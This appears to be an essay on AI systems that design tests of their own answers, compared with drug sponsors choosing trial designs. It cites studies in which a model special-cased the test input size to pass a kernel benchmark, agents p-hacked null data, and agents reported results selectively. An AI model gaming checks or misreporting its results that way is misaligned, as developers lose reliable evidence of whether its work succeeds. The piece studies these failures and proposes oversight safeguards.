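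This is only indirect evidence about test design, because none of the models had to specify a test. A model that aims to please its grader might write an easy test if it expects the grader to check only whether the answer passed, but a strict one if it expects the grader to read the test too.

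## What the drug record predicts for an AI that specifies its own tests

Like a drug's sponsor, an AI system that designs a test of its own answer can choose the comparison, the cases, the measure and which results to report. A simple timing test shows how much these choices can matter.

### A routine that saves 40%, or loses 2%

Suppose a company's computer spends 100 minutes each night converting files. An AI system writes a new conversion routine, says the routine is faster, and supplies a test.

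| File type | Old routine | Saving with the new routine | New routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 minutes | 40% | 6 minutes |
| Spreadsheets | 20 minutes | 5% | 19 minutes |
| Photos | 30 minutes | 0% | 30 minutes |
| Video | 40 minutes | −10% (slower) | 44 minutes |
| Whole night | 100 minutes | 1% | 99 minutes |

The saving on the whole workload is the saving on each file type, weighted by that type's share of the present running time:

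*0.10 × 40% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.30 × 0% + 0.40 × (−10%) = 1%*

Suppose also that the developer could have tuned the old routine, perhaps by giving it more memory, and that this would have cut the night to 97 minutes. The new routine is then two minutes slower than a well-configured version of the old one. The reported saving depends on the test:

| Test | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Text files only | 40% |
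| All four types, each counted equally | 8.75% |
| Whole workload, best of ten timings | About 4% |
| Whole workload, typical timing | 1% |
| Whole workload, against the tuned old routine | −2% |

The third figure assumes that random delays typically shift a measured saving by about two percentage points. All of these numbers are true. If the AI system supplies the text-file test, the developer will get 40% every time she runs it.

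Real programs have the same problem. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) studied AI-written GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. GPT-5.6 beat the existing software on 22 of 56 problems, and its winning kernels were typically 1.235 times as fast. But language models spend most of their running time on operations that engineers have already optimised heavily. Using a weighted sum like the one above, they estimated that such kernels would save only 1.3% to 2.5% of the total time on three language-model workloads, but 8.6% on a system that recommends products.

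### Four predictions

If AI systems behave like drug sponsors, their tests should flatter their answers in four ways. The evidence so far is uneven:

| Choice in a drug trial | Prediction for an AI system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A weak comparator, or a rival drug at the wrong dose | It compares its answer with an untuned baseline | Untested |
| Patients who are likely to do well | It tests its answer on cases the answer handles well | Supported, mostly because of shared mistakes |
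| A convenient endpoint | It picks the measure that makes its answer look best | Unsupported |
| Unpublished failures | It shows only the successful run | Supported, but models differ |

An untuned baseline can make slower code look faster. KernelBench, a standard set of 250 problems, asks AI models to write kernels that run faster than PyTorch, a widely used software library. The usual comparison runs PyTorch in a slow mode, although one line of code switches on a faster one. In that comparison, kernels by GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switched on the faster mode and added hidden correctness tests, and the figure fell to 0.88, which means the kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On problems that chain several operations together, the faster mode alone lowered the figure from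 1.67 to 0.88.

This is much like giving a rival drug at too low a dose, but the people who built KernelBench, not the models, chose that baseline. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether an AI system would leave the old method untuned if it chose the baseline itself. I expect it would, because the old code is already there and tuning it takes extra work.

The evidence on test cases is more reassuring. The systems that Luo and colleagues studied didn't seek out benchmarks that suited their own methods. But a model can also fit its answer to the test cases. One KernelBench problem requires a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero, but the standard test inputs are all positive. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input was the size used in the test and, if so, returned the numbers unchanged. The kernel passed, with a measured speed 374 times that of PyTorch.

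Shared misunderstandings have a similar effect without any such trick. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 speed improvements that coding agents had written and software projects had accepted. All 30 came with changes to the project's tests, but 14 altered the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered.

The prediction about convenient measures has less support. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system reported whichever accuracy measure looked better, though The AI Scientist v2 sometimes substituted a measure of its own. A more common fault is to measure nothing. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 speed improvements by agents with 1,130 by people. Among those that offered some evidence, only 51% of the agents' and 52% of the people's included a performance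 figure, so the fault is about as common in people's work as in that of AI systems.

The prediction about successful runs has the most striking support. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen in advance would give a statistically significant result about 5% of the time, but the agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time.

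That request practically invites agents to search for a favourable analysis, but they don't always do so. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis regardless of the result. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two agents told to choose the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one agent changed its verdict. Cochrane found a similar mismatch between results and conclusions in industry trials.

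### Who else compares AI tests with drug trials

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI developers can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as drug companies can't approve their own drugs. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point to clinical trials and aviation as fields where compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports make information more reliable than private incentives would. Both arguments concern companies that test their own AI models, so they apply only indirectly to a model that tests its own answer.

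In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers, who increasingly run behavioural experiments on AI models, should register their plans in advance, citing clinical trials as the precedent. Registration is needed because these experiments can be designed in many reasonable ways and each try costs very little. To illustrate this, Vaccaro used 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to be pulled towards a number one has just seen. The results ranged from strong anchoring to its opposite, depending on the model, the wording and other details.

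*AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) warns that "AI is not a pill", because surgical AI mostly changes how surgeons work. If the same surgeon treats patients with and without it, habits learned from the AI can carry over into the comparison group, so the paper favours randomising whole hospitals or surgeons. This is a good objection to copying the format of a drug trial, but it doesn't affect the argument about who chooses the comparison, because a developer could also pick a weak comparison in a trial that randomises hospitals.

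### Where the parallel is weak

The most obvious difference between a drug company and an AI system is motive. Doctors know that Vertex wanted suzetrigine to succeed, so they know which way to discount its claims. An AI system may gain nothing if its payment code passes, but training may still have given it a preference for passing, as the experiments on o3 suggest, or a preference on some other matter. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies. Claude models disclosed the conflict of interest in only a small fraction of their answers.

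I don't think an AI's lack of a clear motive is very reassuring. A test it designs can still fail because the test and the answer rest on the same misunderstanding. This is also harder to correct for than bias from a motive, since the evaluator can't tell in advance which direction the error will be in.

A regulator can't repeat a $35 million trial to check one detail, but the developer can time the file conversion again tonight, and try it on video. However, because the test is so easy to run, the developer learns almost nothing from an AI system's willingness to run it, unlike a sponsor's willingness to pay for a trial in Tetenov's model.

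When tests take little effort to run, an AI system can also easily search in private for one that its answer passes. A drug company needs ethics approval and willing patients for every trial, so it leaves documents behind even when it publishes nothing. An AI system can try a hundred test designs before the developer sees one, and it may not have to run them if it can work out by reasoning which ones its answer would pass.

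The evaluator does have one advantage that no regulator has, which is that she can reset an AI system and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct for private search. They replay the agent on random parts of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose the analysis has a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a result this favourable would occur 3% of the time if there were no effect. If the agent chooses the analysis twice as often when it looks that good as it does overall, then by Bayes' rule the figure becomes:

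*0.03 × 2 = 0.06*

The result is no longer significant at the usual threshold. In one application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The agents' attempts to correct for multiple tests didn't solve the problem either, because which tests they corrected for also depended on what they had seen.

A drug company that oversells a product may face lawsuits, hostile clinical trials run by rivals, and a damaged reputation. Merck eventually had to withdraw Vioxx. An AI system faces none of this directly, though its developer might. Agents do acquire something like a reputation within each project they work on. Qi and colleagues found that projects accepted 31% to 37% of proposed speed improvements from agents with a poor or short record, and 70% from those with a good one. But that record is based on earlier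 acceptances, which don't show that the improvements worked. Of the 30 accepted changes that the researchers re-ran, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse.

The evaluator may also understand the test less well than a regulator understands a trial. The FDA has statisticians and months to review one. In one example from Qi and colleagues' paper, the agent Devin changed the scheduling program Cal.com to cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Devin's test passed anything under two seconds, so code 28 times slower than claimed would have passed. A generous limit is sensible because machines vary in speed, though a maintainer suggested lowering it to one second. The project accepted the change in just over an hour, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

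A software test is easier to inspect than a drug trial. Readers of Pfizer's antifungal trials couldn't get separate results for two of the drugs. A developer can read every line of a test, but that helps only if she knows what to look for.

### Fixing the test before the answer

Trial registration has a direct equivalent for AI systems. The system writes its test, and the developer saves a copy before the system writes its answer. This prevents the system from choosing cases or measures after seeing which ones turn out well. It should also reduce mistakes copied from the answer into the test, since models write better tests when they haven't just written faulty code.

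*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of fixing a data analysis before seeing the results. The paper gives the example of a migraine drug that shows no overall effect but seems to work in one group when an analyst divides the data by age and sex. Eleven models analysed randomised experiments in which the treatment did nothing. When the models could revise their analysis after seeing the results, they reported a false effect in 11.1% of experiments. When the researchers locked the analysis of each batch of data before revealing its outcomes, the rate fell to 6.8%, about the same as for analyses the models chose before seeing any results (7.5%).

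Fixing the test in advance causes little trouble when the developer knows what she wants, such as a faster conversion. It is awkward when she doesn't. For example, it is hard to specify a test for the cause of a fault before anyone has a theory about it. The batch method is a useful compromise that lets the system learn from one batch of data, but only to improve the analysis of the next.

The method fails if the system has already worked out its answer, or tried out the test, before it commits. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary registration can't protect research that uses language models to label or generate data. It proposes registering a plan for the next model instead, which nobody can have tried yet. For the file routine, this would mean fixing the test today and running it on tomorrow's files. Even then, the system could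 propose an easy test. If it commits in advance to timing only text files, it will still report 40%.

### Baseline and cases named by the user

Germany's payers name the comparator they want, and a developer could likewise ask the AI system to time the new routine on a full night's files against the old routine in its best configuration. This constrains both the baseline and the test cases, and in the example it changes the result from a 40% gain to a 2% loss.

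The developer has to specify the baseline precisely. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a set of problems in which agents try to improve AI training methods, describes its baseline rule as the strictest available. The existing code runs on the same hardware as the agent's version, with the same time limit and scoring. The rule prevents a win through extra resources but doesn't require anyone to tune the old code, so it would give a gain of 1% for the file conversion. The developer could ask the system to spend as much effort tuning the old routine as writing the new one, preferably in a separate session, so that it isn't improving code that competes with its own answer.

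The main drawback is the time it takes her. She needs to know how much of the night each file type takes, and she may have gone to an AI system to avoid having to find out. She may also specify the wrong comparison, or specify her cases so precisely that the system fits its answer to them, as GPT-5.5 did with the positive numbers.

She also can't count on the system to object to a poor choice. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that never questioned the measure it was given, though its designers had deliberately made that measure impossible to change. Reporting several measures and explaining why each mattered helped somewhat, but people still had to check the work between runs.

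### A complete log of the tests

With a complete log, the system has less freedom to choose which run to show. If it timed all four file types and reported only text, the developer could find the other three results in the log. If it ran ten tests, the developer would know to apply a stricter standard of evidence to each.

The log has to come from the software that runs the system's commands, because a system that leaves failures out of its answer could leave them out of its own account too. Reading the logs takes much more work than storing them. Even with the logs and code, the AI model that audited projects for Luo and colleagues missed a third of the projects in which results were selected by their test scores, and it wrongly flagged 27% of the sound ones.

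A log also can't record a test that the system rejected without running. Replaying the system can reveal that kind of selection, but it takes many extra runs. It also requires the system to behave consistently, to report its analysis accurately, and to get the same instructions each time.

### A second test from someone who hasn't seen the answer

A second tester, either a person or another AI system, who knows the request but not the answer can't tailor the test cases to that answer. In the file example, a tester who looked at an ordinary night's work would probably include video, since video takes the most time.

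*Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest real experiment. Coding agents had proposed changes that they said would make programs faster. The researchers gave another agent the old and new code, hid the claim, and asked it for a workload that would run the changed lines. It produced a usable workload for 91 of 150 changes, at about $0.37 per change. The researchers then timed the old version, the new version and the old version again, using the two old timings to see how much the results varied when the code stayed the same. Of the 82 changes they analysed, 32 made the code faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower.

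This doesn't prove that 50 of the claims were wrong. A tester who doesn't know the purpose of a change may miss the conditions in which it helps. For example, a change that stores results for reuse saves nothing if the workload uses each result only once. In another workload, a folder of thumbnails contained 500 unrelated files, and the new version took 11 times as long as the old. That could be a serious flaw or a situation no user would meet, and someone who knows the program has to decide which. The tester in this experiment also saw the new code, so it was blind only to the claim. Hiding the code as well would do more to prevent tailoring, but the tester might then miss the changed part.

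A second AI system may also misread the request the same way as the first. Sehgal and colleagues used Claude models to extract the claims and write the workloads, and Claude Code was one of the agents they studied. A different company's model, or a person, would be safer.

An imperfect second test can still be useful. Cuadron and Gupta deliberately told agents that some of their correct work had failed. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of projects completed by at most two percentage points, because the agents usually left the work in a passing state. They also found that telling agents once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of telling them only that something was wrong.

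A second test becomes less informative with repeated use. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss hospitals that use one AI model to grade another's writing. If a team keeps the versions that the grader scores highest, it may select for errors the grader misses. They conclude that each change made this way needs its own independent clinical test. By the same reasoning, an answer that has been revised ten times against the same second test needs a new test.

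### Random repeats on fresh cases

Testing with new cases and repeating the tests help catch answers that fit only the known cases or passed by luck. New cases can be simple to make. For their hidden tests, Zhang and colleagues made the standard inputs three times larger, a hundred times smaller, or negative. The negative inputs are enough to catch a kernel that returns its input unchanged, and the model doesn't have to produce a new answer.

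The developer could draw files at random from last month's work, with each file's chance of selection proportional to its running time. If every file of a given type behaves alike, the average saving in a sample of 100 files will usually fall within about three percentage points of the true 1%, which is close enough to refute a claim of 40%. To find out whether the routine helps at all, she would need about 800 files to get within one point. For a laboratory experiment or a machine that somebody has to build, even a few repeats may cost too much.

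Speed is also unusually easy to check on new files, since any conversion can be timed. To check whether the conversions are correct, somebody has to know what each converted file should contain. If the AI system supplies those expected results, it can repeat its own mistake in all of them.

Keeping test cases secret helps keep them fresh, though perhaps not always. In Dave and colleagues' simulation of the AI market, most private benchmarks brought scores closer to users' satisfaction, but a few widened the gap. The simulation is highly simplified, and its builders treat the result as a hypothesis.

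Choosing test files at random doesn't help if the tests always run on the same unrepresentative computer. *KernelBenchX* (2026) reports that 18% of correct AI-written kernels were slower than PyTorch on one model of graphics chip and 76% on another. A developer who tests only on her own machine could repeat the timing hundreds of times and still send her customers a slower program.
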